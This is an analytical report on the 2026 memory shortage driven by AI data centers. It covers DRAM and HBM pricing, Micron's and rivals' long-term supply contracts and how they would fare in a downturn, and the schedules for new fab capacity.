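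The other big purchase is solid-state drives, where data centers keep models, the documents those models use and some of the saved state of long conversations. TrendForce expects demand for data center drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Buyers have already claimed most of the additional supply. HBM doesn't use NAND flash, the memory that stores data in these drives, so it affects their supply indirectly. For example, many of the drives also contain some DRAM, and TrendForce reported in July that a DRAM shortage was holding back production of small, fast drives.

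CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that data centers will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Since HBM is only about 9% of DRAM bits, most of what data centers buy must be ordinary server DRAM and flash storage. This supports the broader account Burke and colleagues gave in September more than it supports an explanation based mainly on HBM.

PC makers are also competing with cloud companies for standard chips. Memory makers have been moving capacity from PC DRAM to server DRAM, and TrendForce expects South Korean makers to produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). Moving wafers to server memory reduces the supply for PCs, just as moving them to HBM does.

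### Contract prices through 2026

After rising 93–98% in the first quarter, contract prices kept climbing, though more slowly. At the end of June, Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that second-quarter gains were also substantial, and that the shortage had spread from HBM to almost all kinds of memory.

Two sets of figures for the rest of the year do not match. TrendForce's own surveys put the rise in conventional DRAM prices at 13–18% in the third quarter and forecast another 10–15% in the fourth. Press reports that TrendForce cited in October gave much larger DRAM price rises of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Both sets show the increases getting smaller.

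Even without the second quarter, TrendForce's figures multiply to between 2.4 and 2.7 times the price at the end of 2025. The true figure is probably much higher. The research firm Counterpoint found that third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Revenue for the same quantity of memory was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

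In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with complete results, the industry's DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion, 24.5% more than in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Revenue had been $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce attributed the rise in contract prices mainly to North American cloud companies, which signed long-term agreements and then ordered still more RDIMMs, the ordinary memory modules used in servers.

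Old types of memory have become expensive too. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, a standard PC part from the previous generation, reached a record average contract price of $27.50 in October, up from $26 in September and $2.90 in June 2016, when TrendForce began tracking it. But buyers were starting to refuse larger increases. Cailian Press reports that some makers asked for 15–20% more in the fourth-quarter negotiations, which stalled large deals.

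TrendForce gives two reasons for the slowdown. Price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and PC and phone makers can't absorb much more. Neither is a sign that memory has become plentiful. Bit supply is expected to grow in the fourth quarter, but TrendForce still forecasts higher prices.

### Is HBM still a commodity?

If memory is no longer a commodity that buyers can get from any maker, prices are less likely to collapse in the next glut. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim: "Memory is no longer a cyclical commodity." It argues that each new AI service permanently adds to memory demand, whereas consumer demand rises and falls with the seasons and with upgrades.

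That argument is about how steady demand is, not whether buyers can switch between sellers. Oil is a commodity even when demand for it is steady. IDC also warns that HBM prices "could shift quickly, in either direction" as more producers enter, and that the conditions behind the price rises won't last indefinitely. Morehead similarly calls memory "no longer a commodity product" but accepts that makers may overbuild and the price of a stack may fall.

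The better argument applies only to HBM and starts with qualification, in which an AI chip company tests each maker's stacks with its own processor for speed, heat and reliability before placing large orders. A maker can have a finished product and still sell little of it until it passes. Samsung announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 but was not reported to have passed Nvidia's tests until September 2025. In its *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*, TrendForce expects qualification to shape the makers' shares of HBM4 as well.

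Switching suppliers is also costly after qualification, so buyers have good reason to stay with one whose HBM stacks already work. A company can replace a faulty DDR5 module in minutes, but it can't remove an HBM stack from a finished AI processor. A bad stack can therefore waste the whole package, including a processor worth far more than the memory.

Custom base dies could tie memory makers and their customers more closely. Until recently, the base die was a fairly simple part that memory makers produced themselves. With HBM4, SK hynix has moved production of it to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and Samsung has moved it to its own contract chip business. The more advanced circuits made there leave room for functions that a particular customer wants. A customer that builds its processor around such a die would need a new design and new tests to change supplier. Hutcheson writes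 in *The HBM race* that the chip designer, the memory maker and the chip factory must work closely together to make a viable product.

Most of this customization is still to come. Micron's HBM4E, due in 2027, will first follow the standard set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, and custom versions will come later. Bhatia said customers were willing to pay extra for them. Micron has an interest in customization, which its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) presents as a way to set its products apart from its rivals'.

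Hutcheson would be surprised if HBM became standardized, since makers would be giving up their advantage. But JEDEC already standardizes how HBM connects to a processor, and the large buyers want suppliers to compete. JEDEC set a precedent in 2009 when it standardized the mobile memory LPDDR2. Patel and colleagues argue that this left makers with little to distinguish their products and weakened their control over prices. Mobile memory became more of a commodity just as the smartphone boom was starting.

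HBM also has only three sellers and a few very large buyers. Nvidia is the largest buyer, and Google's demand is growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026). SK hynix still leads in supply, but Samsung is catching up. Large buyers can qualify two or three makers for the same processor and split their orders between them. Only makers that pass the buyer's qualification tests can compete, but once several have passed, they have to compete on price, at least for the standard versions. If one buyer cuts its plans, the makers may have nobody else to buy the stacks meant for it.

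HBM is still a small part of the business. About 91% of DRAM bits and 78% of wafers in 2026 are conventional, and most of that is standard memory. As the three large makers moved to newer products, the smaller Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond filled some of the gaps, as suppliers in a commodity market do during a shortage. Their DRAM revenue rose by 60% and 49% in the third quarter alone, according to Evertiq.

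HBM is only partly a commodity, and may become less of one if custom designs spread. Memory as a whole is still a commodity.

### Do high DRAM prices pull wafers back from HBM?

In January 2026, Jishnu and Ansari (2026) wrote in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM's much higher margins were encouraging makers to favour it over conventional DRAM. They also reported forecasts of price rises that would soon end that margin advantage. Analysts expected Samsung's average price for conventional DRAM to rise by 116% in 2026 and its HBM price by only 8%, while the forecasts for SK hynix were 78% and 1%.

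The difference arises mostly because makers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so prices agreed before the worst of the shortage stayed in force while DDR5 prices soared. TrendForce estimated in June that a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules had brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter.

HBM may have brought in far less revenue per wafer than conventional DRAM. TechInsights found in the second quarter that HBM was selling at almost the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, despite costing about three times as much to make. If a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits, it brings in a third of the revenue at the same price per bit. HBM would need to sell for about three times as much per bit to match conventional DRAM's revenue per wafer.

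On those numbers, a maker looking only at this year's profit would have moved wafers out of HBM. The three large makers don't seem to have moved many, since TrendForce still expects HBM's share of their wafers to keep rising. They had already promised much of their 2026 output, and had bought stacking equipment that they couldn't use for DDR5. They also had to think about the next generation, because a maker that cut back on HBM in 2026 could lose its place as a supplier to Nvidia or Google for years. AI processors can't work without HBM, so a severe shortage of it would also slow the construction of data centers that buy DDR5.

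The makers could push for higher HBM prices because they had the option of making conventional DRAM instead. TrendForce said in June that they would divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they could get for 2027, which it expected to be several times higher. *美光电话会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that by the end of September Micron had agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices, and that Mehrotra said these had narrowed the gap in margins with conventional DRAM. If the gap had only narrowed, Micron was presumably still earning lower margins on HBM.

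TrendForce's forecast for 2027 suggests the same. The firm expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The old DDR4 chip at $27.50 already costs about $3.44 per gigabit. DDR4 is unusually scarce because the large makers are abandoning it, so this comparison understates the usual price gap between HBM and ordinary memory. Even so, it is odd for the most advanced memory on the market to cost so little more than a last-generation PC part.

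High prices for ordinary memory have therefore done more to raise the price of HBM than to bring wafers back from it. They haven't brought much supply back to PC buyers either. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports in its headline that the unit selling this memory was the only one at Micron to ship less that quarter. Such a margin would normally attract more supply, but Micron's company-wide gross margin was 87%, so it had little reason to favour consumers over data centers.

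The link between the two prices also weakens the idea that HBM can protect makers in a downturn. If DDR5 prices fell far enough, HBM would again be the more profitable use of a wafer, and all three makers would want more HBM orders at the same time. Their customers would know this and could press for lower HBM prices in the annual negotiations. If AI companies instead cut their HBM orders when HBM had 30% of wafers, moving a third of those wafers back to conventional memory would raise its output by about 14% without any new fabs.

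Hutcheson, of TechInsights, thinks the memory market is still cyclical, but less so because of HBM. That depends on HBM becoming a larger part of the makers' income, but TrendForce expected its share of total DRAM revenue to slip in 2026. It expected HBM revenue to surge, but revenue from ordinary memory to grow even faster in the current boom.

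## What do the long-term agreements guarantee, and would they hold in a downturn?

Micron's long-term agreements oblige customers to pay for a set amount of memory every year, and the largest ones generally run until the end of 2030. They give Micron much less protection on price, which can probably fall by more than half before it reaches the agreed minimum. Even at that minimum, Micron would earn a large profit on the memory it sells under contract. It is unclear whether customers would keep paying the minimum price if the same chips were far cheaper elsewhere.

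### What the contracts say

Micron has disclosed more about its terms than any other large maker, mostly in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, the transcript of its call with investors on 24 June 2026. By then it had signed 16 strategic customer agreements (SCAs), four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry.

Each agreement commits the customer to buy a set volume each year. The seven agreements with large and medium-sized customers generally run for five years, from 2026 through 2030, and the nine automotive ones for three. On a second call that day, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told analysts that no customer has a right to cancel. The agreements are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay for the committed volume whether or not it still wants the chips.

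Micron's largest agreements generally set a floor and a ceiling for the price of existing products, and the two sides negotiate a price within that range every quarter. The ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, so Micron gave up any further price rises on these products, but that price was already extraordinarily high. Several other agreements, which account for a modest part of the revenue, either fix the price or let it follow the market without limits. Customers with no price limits have promised to buy a certain volume, but Micron has no protection if the price collapses.

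The contracts also leave some future prices open. Customers will pay a premium for new generations of memory, such as DDR6 or the next version of HBM, but Micron has yet to negotiate those premiums. Customers will probably move to newer products before 2030, and in a glut they could argue for a small premium.

As security, Micron's customers are providing about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron can use the cash but must return it on an agreed schedule, mostly in the second half of the term, so the deposits are not advance payments for chips. If a customer fails to buy what it promised, Micron can keep part of the deposit and still pursue the customer for the rest of what it owes.

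Some press reports make the terms sound stricter than Micron does. Fortune (2026) wrote of "rigid pricing terms" and reported that customers who back out don't get their money back. According to Micron, the price of most of the contracted memory can change every quarter, and the company may keep the deposit but doesn't do so automatically. Fortune also described the four largest customers as hyperscalers, while Micron said only that the signed agreements included some hyperscalers.

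Fourteen of Micron's 16 agreements are worth about $100 billion at the lowest prices and volumes they allow. S&P Global (2026) calls this the minimum revenue that Micron can enforce. Spread over the four and a half years that remained in June, it is about $22 billion a year. Micron was then forecasting revenue of $50 billion for the next quarter, an annual rate of $200 billion, so the agreements guaranteed about 11% of that.

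UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked about this gap on the Micron call. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra answered that the agreements cover about a quarter of revenue and that he expects them to bring in far more than the minimum. The two figures are compatible, since one is a forecast and the other is based on the worst outcome the contracts permit. Even that outcome is quite good by past standards, as Micron's revenue from all its customers was only $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023.

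### How far contract prices can fall

Micron has not published its floor prices, but it says that its gross margin at those prices would be well above that of the best quarter in any past cycle. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put that earlier peak at about 60–62%.

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. At a 62% margin, the price is 2.6 times the cost (1 ÷ 0.38). Micron's margin in the quarter it reported in June was 84.9%, so its average price was 6.6 times the cost (1 ÷ 0.151). A price floor with a 62% margin would therefore be about 40% of the mid-2026 price, and one with a 70% margin would be about 50%.

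The contract totals point to a similar level. A quarter of Micron's revenue at mid-2026 rates would be $50 billion a year, and the guaranteed minimum is $22 billion, or 44% of that. The comparison is crude because the $100 billion total leaves out two agreements and counts only minimum volumes. Sankar estimated a floor of about $700, or 47% of the price, for a 64-gigabyte server module that was selling for $1,500. Mehrotra declined to discuss specific prices.

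A price floor of around 45% of the mid-2026 level is consistent with all of this. The price of contracted memory could then fall by more than half and still be three times the production cost.

### How much of each maker's output the contracts cover

The other memory makers have also moved toward long-term agreements. SK hynix has signed them with 14 large customers, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). These agreements typically last five years, and prices reflect market conditions within a range agreed with each customer. Burke and colleagues quote what Samsung and the flash memory makers SanDisk and Kioxia said on their earnings calls about how much their agreements cover.

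| Maker | Share covered | Share of what | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND | Bits | Term of the agreements, generally to 2030 for the largest | Signed by June 2026 |
| Micron | About 25% | Revenue | Term of the agreements | Company's estimate for the same agreements |
| Micron | About half or more | Revenue | Once all planned agreements are in place | Target |
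| SK hynix | More than half | Production capacity | 2027 and 2028 | Signed by October 2026 |
| Samsung | 60–70% | Production capacity | Not specified | Plan |
| SanDisk | 50%, then 67% | Bits | 2027, then 2028 | Allocated to agreements |
| Kioxia | 50% | Volume | 2028 | Target |

These percentages are not directly comparable. HBM takes about 22% of DRAM wafers but supplies about 9% of bits. If a maker with that mix had only its HBM under contract, it could report coverage of 22% by capacity or 9% by bits. SK hynix sells a lot of HBM, so its coverage may be lower in bits than in capacity.

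Coverage measured by revenue also changes with market prices. If half of a maker's bits are under contract at a floor of $45 and the other half sell on the open market for $15, the contracts bring in 75% of its revenue. The maker would therefore report a big increase in coverage during a slump without signing any new contracts.

SK hynix's figure is probably the most informative in the table because it covers signed agreements for specific years. Samsung's higher figure of 60–70% is a plan. Samsung had signed five data center companies and was in the final stages of talks with five more customers, but it had not said that those ten would account for all of it.

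### Who wanted the contracts?

Samsung turned down multi-year deals in late 2025 but sought them a few months later. The simplest explanation is how fast prices were rising. Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, so a maker that had fixed its price in December would soon have been selling at about half the market rate. By the third quarter, prices were rising much more slowly. Makers then had less to lose from a price ceiling and much more to gain from a floor, since prices were far above cost.

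Customers also wanted the contracts, or at least the supply. Sadana said on the second Micron call that the agreements covered less memory than customers had asked for, and that Micron spent much of the negotiations explaining that it couldn't offer more. He has an obvious reason to emphasize strong demand, but $18 billion in deposits is hard to explain without strong demand. Customers probably did not want the floor, but in a shortage they had to accept it to get the memory.

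Micron accepted a price ceiling in exchange for steadier income. In its press release that month, it said the agreements would "significantly enhance the durability and predictability" of its results. Mehrotra told investors that he could not see when supply would catch up with demand, but a company certain that the shortage would last would have little reason to cap its prices for five years. Micron seems to be less certain than its public statements suggest, or at least willing to give up some potential income for protection against a downturn.

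Once all the planned agreements are in place, Micron expects only about 40% of its revenue to come from those with fixed prices or ceilings near the second-quarter level. The rest will rise or fall with the market.

Mehrotra also said the agreements give Micron more confidence to invest in new capacity. That makes sense for Micron, but if every maker builds more because it has contracts, the contracts could help cause the glut they are meant to protect against.

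### Would contracts have prevented Micron's losses in 2023?

Micron's revenue fell 49%, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. If contracts had fully protected half of the 2022 revenue and the other half had still fallen 49%, the total would have been about $23.1 billion, a drop of 25%. The extra $7.6 billion would have been enough to turn the year's $5.83 billion net loss into a profit.

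This calculation assumes that:

- the contracted customers bought as much as in 2022, at 2022 prices;
- none of them defaulted or renegotiated;
- Micron's costs stayed the same;
- prices for everyone else fell no further than they did in reality.

The first assumption greatly overstates the protection in the contracts Micron has signed, because their prices can fall. With a floor at 45% of the 2022 price, the contracts would have guaranteed only $6.9 billion on the protected half, which brought in about $7.75 billion without that protection. A bust with as large a fall in revenue as 2023's would not have reached the floor.

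The contracts look much more valuable in a test that starts from mid-2026 prices. If the mid-2026 price is set at $100, memory costs about $15 to produce. In a bust that pushes the open-market price down to cost, uncontracted memory would sell for $15 and contracted memory for $45. With half of Micron's output under contract, its average price would be $30, for a gross margin of 50%. With a quarter under contract, the average would be $22.50 and the margin 33%. Micron's gross margin in fiscal 2023 was minus 9%.

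The contracts could keep Micron profitable in a severe bust, even though its average price would fall by 70% or more. They protect a minimum profit on each contracted chip but do little to protect revenue. That minimum is high because Micron negotiated it during the most profitable period in its history.

The Chinese business site Huxiu ran a similar test in *内存厂还会有周期吗？* ("Will memory makers still have cycles?", 2026). It kept Micron's actual output, costs and expenses for 2023 but assumed that half of revenue came from contracts with a price floor that gives a 62% gross margin. All four financial measures in the test became positive, including free cash flow, which had been minus $6.1 billion. Huxiu reports the same result for the busts of 2009 and 2016. It calculates that a maker needs contracts covering 41–49% of revenue to get through a bust like that of 2023.

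The weakness of Huxiu's test is its floor price. A 62% margin means a price of 2.6 times cost, while Micron's gross margin of about 45% in fiscal 2022, before the bust, means 1.8 times cost. The test therefore assumes that customers would have agreed to a minimum price more than 40% above what they were paying, and no one would have signed that. The test does show that a maker with 2026's contracts could survive a year like 2023, but not that contracts available before earlier busts would have prevented the losses. Its 41–49% threshold depends on the same floor price.

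Micron's signed agreements cover about a quarter of its revenue, well below that threshold. Its target is half or more, which would be slightly above the threshold.

### Who absorbs the rise or fall in prices?

We can use the elasticity of demand to estimate how much larger price swings become for buyers without a contract. Suppose a market sells 100 units at $10 each, and demand has an elasticity of 0.5, so a 1% price cut leads buyers to take 0.5% more. Demand then drops by 10 units, but the makers still sell 100. If none of the units are under contract, the price has to fall by about 20%, to $8, before buyers will take the surplus.

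Now suppose contracts fix both price and volume for 60 of the units. The buyers of the other 40 have to absorb the whole ten-unit surplus. That is 25% of their market, so their price has to fall by about 50%, to $5.

The makers' total revenue falls 20%, from $1,000 to $800, with or without contracts. Without contracts, they sell 100 units at $8. With contracts, they receive $600 for the 60 contracted units and $200 for the other 40. The contracts only shift $120 of the cost from the other buyers to the contracted customers.

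The same is true for any level of coverage. If the surplus is a share x of the market, the elasticity is e and contracts cover a share c, then

fall in the open-market price = x / (e × (1 − c))

The open market makes up 1 − c of sales, so total revenue falls by x/e, whatever the value of c.

There is a limit to how far the open-market price can fall. Under the formula, it would fall by 100% at 80% coverage, but makers would shut down production long before that, when the price reached their cash cost. After that point, more contracts do raise the industry's total revenue, because the open-market price can't fall any further.

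Individual makers can gain from contracts even where the industry doesn't. In the example, a maker with all its output under contract loses nothing, while one with no contracts loses half its revenue. Each maker therefore has a reason to sign up customers before its rivals do, which resembles the earlier races to expand.

The example also assumes that contracted customers buy exactly what they agreed to and use all of it. If their own demand drops, they may have memory they don't need, which they could resell or use up before making any extra purchases. Either way, part of the surplus still reaches the open market.

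Most of the large agreements have a price range instead of a fixed price. In a mild glut, a 20% price fall would be well within Micron's range, so contracted customers could negotiate lower prices along with everyone else. They would also have a reason to buy more than their minimum, which would help absorb the surplus. Contracted and open-market prices would diverge only once the market price fell below the range's floor.

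In a shortage, contract and market prices diverge immediately, because the contract ceiling is set at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. If demand rises by 10 units, the price rises by about 20% in a free market, but by about 50% for buyers without contracts when 60 units are fixed by contract.

TrendForce's figures for price increases, 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026 and 10–15% in the fourth, imply that conventional DRAM would end the year 24–36% above its second-quarter price. A customer paying the ceiling price would then pay roughly 20–26% less than the market price. The deal therefore favours contracted customers as soon as prices rise, but favours Micron only after prices have more than halved.

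In *Micron's memory boom*, SiliconANGLE analyst Dave Vellante (2026) starts from the premise that a structural change and a strong memory cycle can coexist. He notes that take-or-pay agreements change how buyers and memory makers share risk. This supports his premise, because prices on the open market can swing more than before while the makers with the most contracts report steadier profits.

### Would customers keep paying in a bust?

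G. Dan Hutcheson doubted in November 2025 that agreements of this kind would last, and Micron's experience gives some support for that doubt. Before the 2023 bust, Micron told investors that annual volume agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier, but its revenue still halved. Those agreements did not fix the price, and customers with full warehouses had a strong negotiating position. According to Huxiu, Mehrotra later recalled large customers pushing the price of an 8-gigabyte DRAM product from around $30 to around $10.

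Unlike earlier agreements, the new ones include deposits and price floors, but the deposits cover only about 22% of the minimum purchases: $22 billion against about $100 billion. At a floor price of $45, that is about $10 of security per unit.

If the market price falls to $40, a customer that breaks its agreement saves $5 a unit on replacement chips but risks losing its $10 deposit, so it should stay. At $35, the saving equals the deposit. If the price falls to the $15 cost of production, the customer saves $30 by leaving. The deposit covers a third of that, and Micron would have to recover the rest through the courts or a settlement.

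Micron will also hold less security if the bust comes in 2029 or 2030, because it returns most of the deposits in the second half of the term. Customers will owe less by then too, but Micron would be repaying billions of dollars while its sales were falling. Its chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said on the Micron investor call that the company would keep enough cash to return the deposits. He also said it planned to increase payments to shareholders from 9 December 2026 and eventually return all its excess cash to them.

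The solar industry has already tested contracts like these. In the 2000s, a shortage of polysilicon, the refined silicon used in most solar panels, led panel makers to sign long take-or-pay contracts and pay deposits. The spot price passed $400 a kilogram in 2008 and was below $20 by the end of 2012. Customers with old contracts were then paying far more for their silicon than their competitors.

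Some buyers paid to end their contracts early. Suntech, a large Chinese panel maker, agreed in 2011 to pay its American supplier MEMC $120 million to end a ten-year contract for silicon wafers, partly by giving up its deposit. MEMC got some compensation but lost the sales guaranteed for the rest of the contract.

Others went to court. The American polysilicon maker Hemlock sued a subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German panel maker, for failing to buy what it had promised. Hemlock won, and in 2017 a US appeals court upheld an award of almost $800 million. But SolarWorld had already filed for insolvency, and the subsidiary could no longer afford to honour the contract.

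Chip companies took a softer approach after the 2021 shortage. Microchip, which makes controllers for cars and industrial equipment, had customers place orders they could not cancel, but when those customers had too much inventory in 2023, it let many of them delay deliveries. The contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries collected payments from some customers that took fewer wafers than agreed, so its contracts gave it some protection. Neither company seems to have thought it worthwhile to make every customer take its full order on schedule.

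Micron's largest customers are much better able to pay than SolarWorld was. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses can't easily claim it is unable to pay, and a court would probably hold it to the contract. But Micron has only a handful of customers that large, and suing one would put sales of its next generation of HBM to that customer at risk. Breaking the contract would be risky for the customer too, because only three companies make HBM and it may need Micron's help in the next shortage.

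Renegotiation therefore seems more likely than full payment or outright default. Micron might, for example, accept a lower price floor in return for a longer contract or a larger volume. This would spread its losses over more years and keep some of the benefit of the original agreement. It would also commit the customer to buying more memory in a market that already has too much.

Investors should be able to see some signs if Micron makes concessions, because accounting rules require it to report each quarter the minimum revenue remaining under its priced contracts. That figure will fall as Micron delivers memory and rise as it signs new agreements. If it falls by much more than deliveries can explain, Micron has probably made concessions.

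How well the contracts hold will depend a lot on what causes the downturn. If makers build too many fabs while AI companies continue to prosper, customers will be annoyed at paying above the market price but able to afford it. If AI spending collapses, memory prices will be at their lowest just when some customers are least able to pay. Micron would then need the price floors most, but they would also be hardest to enforce.

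## How much new memory capacity is coming, and when?

DRAM capacity could grow by about half between 2026 and 2028, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Most of the output from new fabs will reach buyers in 2028 or later, because a finished building still needs a year or more of work before it produces chips in large numbers. SK hynix and Micron are putting up buildings before committing to all the machines, so they can decide later how much memory to make.

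### From an empty site to saleable chips

By early November 2026, builders had finished the frame of the first section of SK hynix's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, and the section as a whole was about 86% complete, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹*, a report in a Korean electronics newspaper. The frame is part of the shell, which builders work on first and which also includes the plants that supply power, water and cooling.

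The cleanroom comes next. It is a hall with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. SK hynix plans to open the first of six cleanrooms in February 2027. The original plan was May, according to Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026).

Crews then install and calibrate the machines, which the chipmaker has to order well in advance. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that SK hynix had placed its first orders for Yongin by July 2026, for enough equipment to process about 20,000 wafers a month.

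Qualification comes next. The maker runs test wafers through hundreds of steps, which takes about three months per batch, and customers test the resulting chips. SK hynix expects Yongin's first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens.

Even then, yield is usually low at first. If 60% of the chips on Yongin's early wafers work, compared with 90% at a mature fab, the first 20,000 wafers a month would produce as many good chips as about 13,300 wafers at the mature fab. SK hynix had an estimated capacity of 620,000 wafers a month in February 2026, so this would add only about 2% to its output.

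Micron told investors in September that new fabs usually take several quarters after their first output to contribute significantly, according to 华尔街见闻's *美光电话会*. A fab with "first wafers" announced for mid-2027 is therefore unlikely to add much memory before 2028.

### Faster ways to add supply

Micron saved time by buying an existing cleanroom. It completed the purchase of a site at Tongluo, Taiwan, in March 2026 and expects meaningful shipments in mid-2027, about 15 months later, compared with nearly five years for its first Idaho fab. But few large, empty cleanrooms are for sale, and the purchase transferred this one from another chipmaker without adding to the world's cleanroom space.

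A prepared site also helps. SK hynix plans to break ground on M17, a NAND fab in Cheongju, in February 2027 and open its first cleanroom 22 months later. It can do this because the land, power and water are already in place beside its existing plants, according to *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026).

Makers can also convert lines from one kind of memory to another. In November 2025, Samsung announced that it would move some NAND production to DRAM (Burch, 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*). This helps DRAM buyers but hurts those who need flash storage.

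The quickest way to get more bits without a new building is to move to a denser process. Micron expected most of its DRAM growth in 2026 to come from its newest process, 1-gamma. But SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that raising output this way faced growing constraints (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨*).

### The main projects

| Project | Earlier plan | Latest schedule | Change | Date and source |
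|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju (DRAM) | Start building in October 2022 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 | Started 18 months late, then accelerated | October 2026, 권 and 박 |
| Micron Idaho 1 (DRAM) | Production in 2025 | First wafers in mid-2027 | About two years late | September 2026, 华尔街见闻 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan (DRAM) | None | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 | New in 2026 | September 2026, 华尔街见闻 |
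| SK hynix Yongin 1 (DRAM) | First cleanroom in May 2027 | First cleanroom in February 2027, production wafers in the fourth quarter | Cleanroom three months earlier | November 2026, 이 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P5 | Paused in early 2024 | Production from 2028 | Restarted | November 2025, Samsung |
| Micron Idaho 2 (DRAM) | None | First wafers at the end of 2028 | Possibly earlier, see below | September 2026, 华尔街见闻 |
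| Micron Japan expansion (DRAM) | None | First output at the end of 2028 | Possibly earlier, see below | September 2026, 华尔街见闻 |
| SK hynix M17, Cheongju (NAND) | None | First cleanroom in December 2028 | New in 2026 | August 2026, Song |
| SK hynix Yongin 2 (DRAM) | All four Yongin fabs by 2045 | First cleanroom in June 2029, all four fabs by 2033 | Whole site 12 years earlier | August 2026, Song |

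The date for M15X comes from *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판* (권 and 박, 2026), a report on SK hynix's October call with investors. Micron's dates for Idaho 2 and the Japanese expansion are uncertain. *美光* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on a UBS conference, puts both in mid-2028, so either Micron has brought them forward by about six months or the report is wrong.

Samsung gives fewer dates. It has been equipping its P4 fab at Pyeongtaek in stages, so some of its new supply will arrive before P5, the next fab there, opens.

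The delays in the table date from the last bust and its aftermath. SK hynix announced M15X in September 2022 and correctly predicted the upturn, but it put off construction when it was losing money and didn't start building until April 2024. Micron broke ground in Idaho in September 2022 and missed its 2025 target. Samsung stopped work on P5 after the losses of 2023. If all three projects had kept to their original timetables, there would have been more memory when AI demand surged.

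The makers sped up their expansion plans only after prices rose, as the cobweb model predicts, though they say they now have contracts to justify doing so.

### Record spending, much of it on buildings

In December 2025 Micron planned to spend about $20 billion on plant and equipment in fiscal 2026, which ended in early September. It raised the figure to more than $25 billion in March and about $27 billion in June, according to Silicon Almanac. Most of the March increase was for cleanrooms and related facilities, and Tongluo was the largest item.

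Micron's September guidance implies capital spending of at least $50 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly twice the fiscal 2026 figure. The company expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half and more in the second. In March it had expected to spend over $10 billion more than in fiscal 2026, which Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported had worried investors.

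The extra spending will add less memory in the short run than its size suggests. Micron told the UBS conference that it would spend nearly half of its fiscal 2027 capital budget on buildings, up from about a third. A third of $27 billion is $9 billion, which leaves $18 billion for equipment. If Micron spends the $55 billion that analysts expect and splits it evenly, it will spend about $27.5 billion each on buildings and equipment. Spending on buildings would triple, but spending on equipment would rise by only about half.

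SK hynix has raised its 2026 budget to the high 40 trillions of won, according to S&P Global (2026). *需求是供应的两倍！* (董) reports that the company expects to spend considerably more in 2027. In June it announced plans to invest 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three South Korean sites, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). That total covers several decades, so it indicates little about supply before 2030. The 54.3 trillion won that the board approved in August for Yongin 2 and M17 is a firmer commitment.

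### What would 50% more capacity do?

*Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (Hwang, 2026), which Counterpoint published in September, projected that DRAM capacity would rise 50% from 2026 to 2028 and reported that the industry had brought its timetable forward by more than six months. The projected growth is about 22% a year, well above the Commercial Times estimate of 10–15%.

The difference matters a great deal for conventional DRAM. If total capacity grows 22% in 2027 while HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% to 30%, conventional DRAM capacity grows by about 10%. On the Commercial Times figures, it barely grows. The 10% figure is probably too high for 2027, since many of the new fabs start late that year or in 2028, but growth could reach that rate once they are running.

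Micron is less optimistic about supply and expects the world's output of memory bits to grow by just over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028. That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's estimate. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, its growing share of wafers would reduce average bits per wafer by about 6% a year. For both forecasts to be right, denser processes would have to raise bits per wafer by only about 5% a year. If they raised it by 12%, total bits would grow by about 29% a year.

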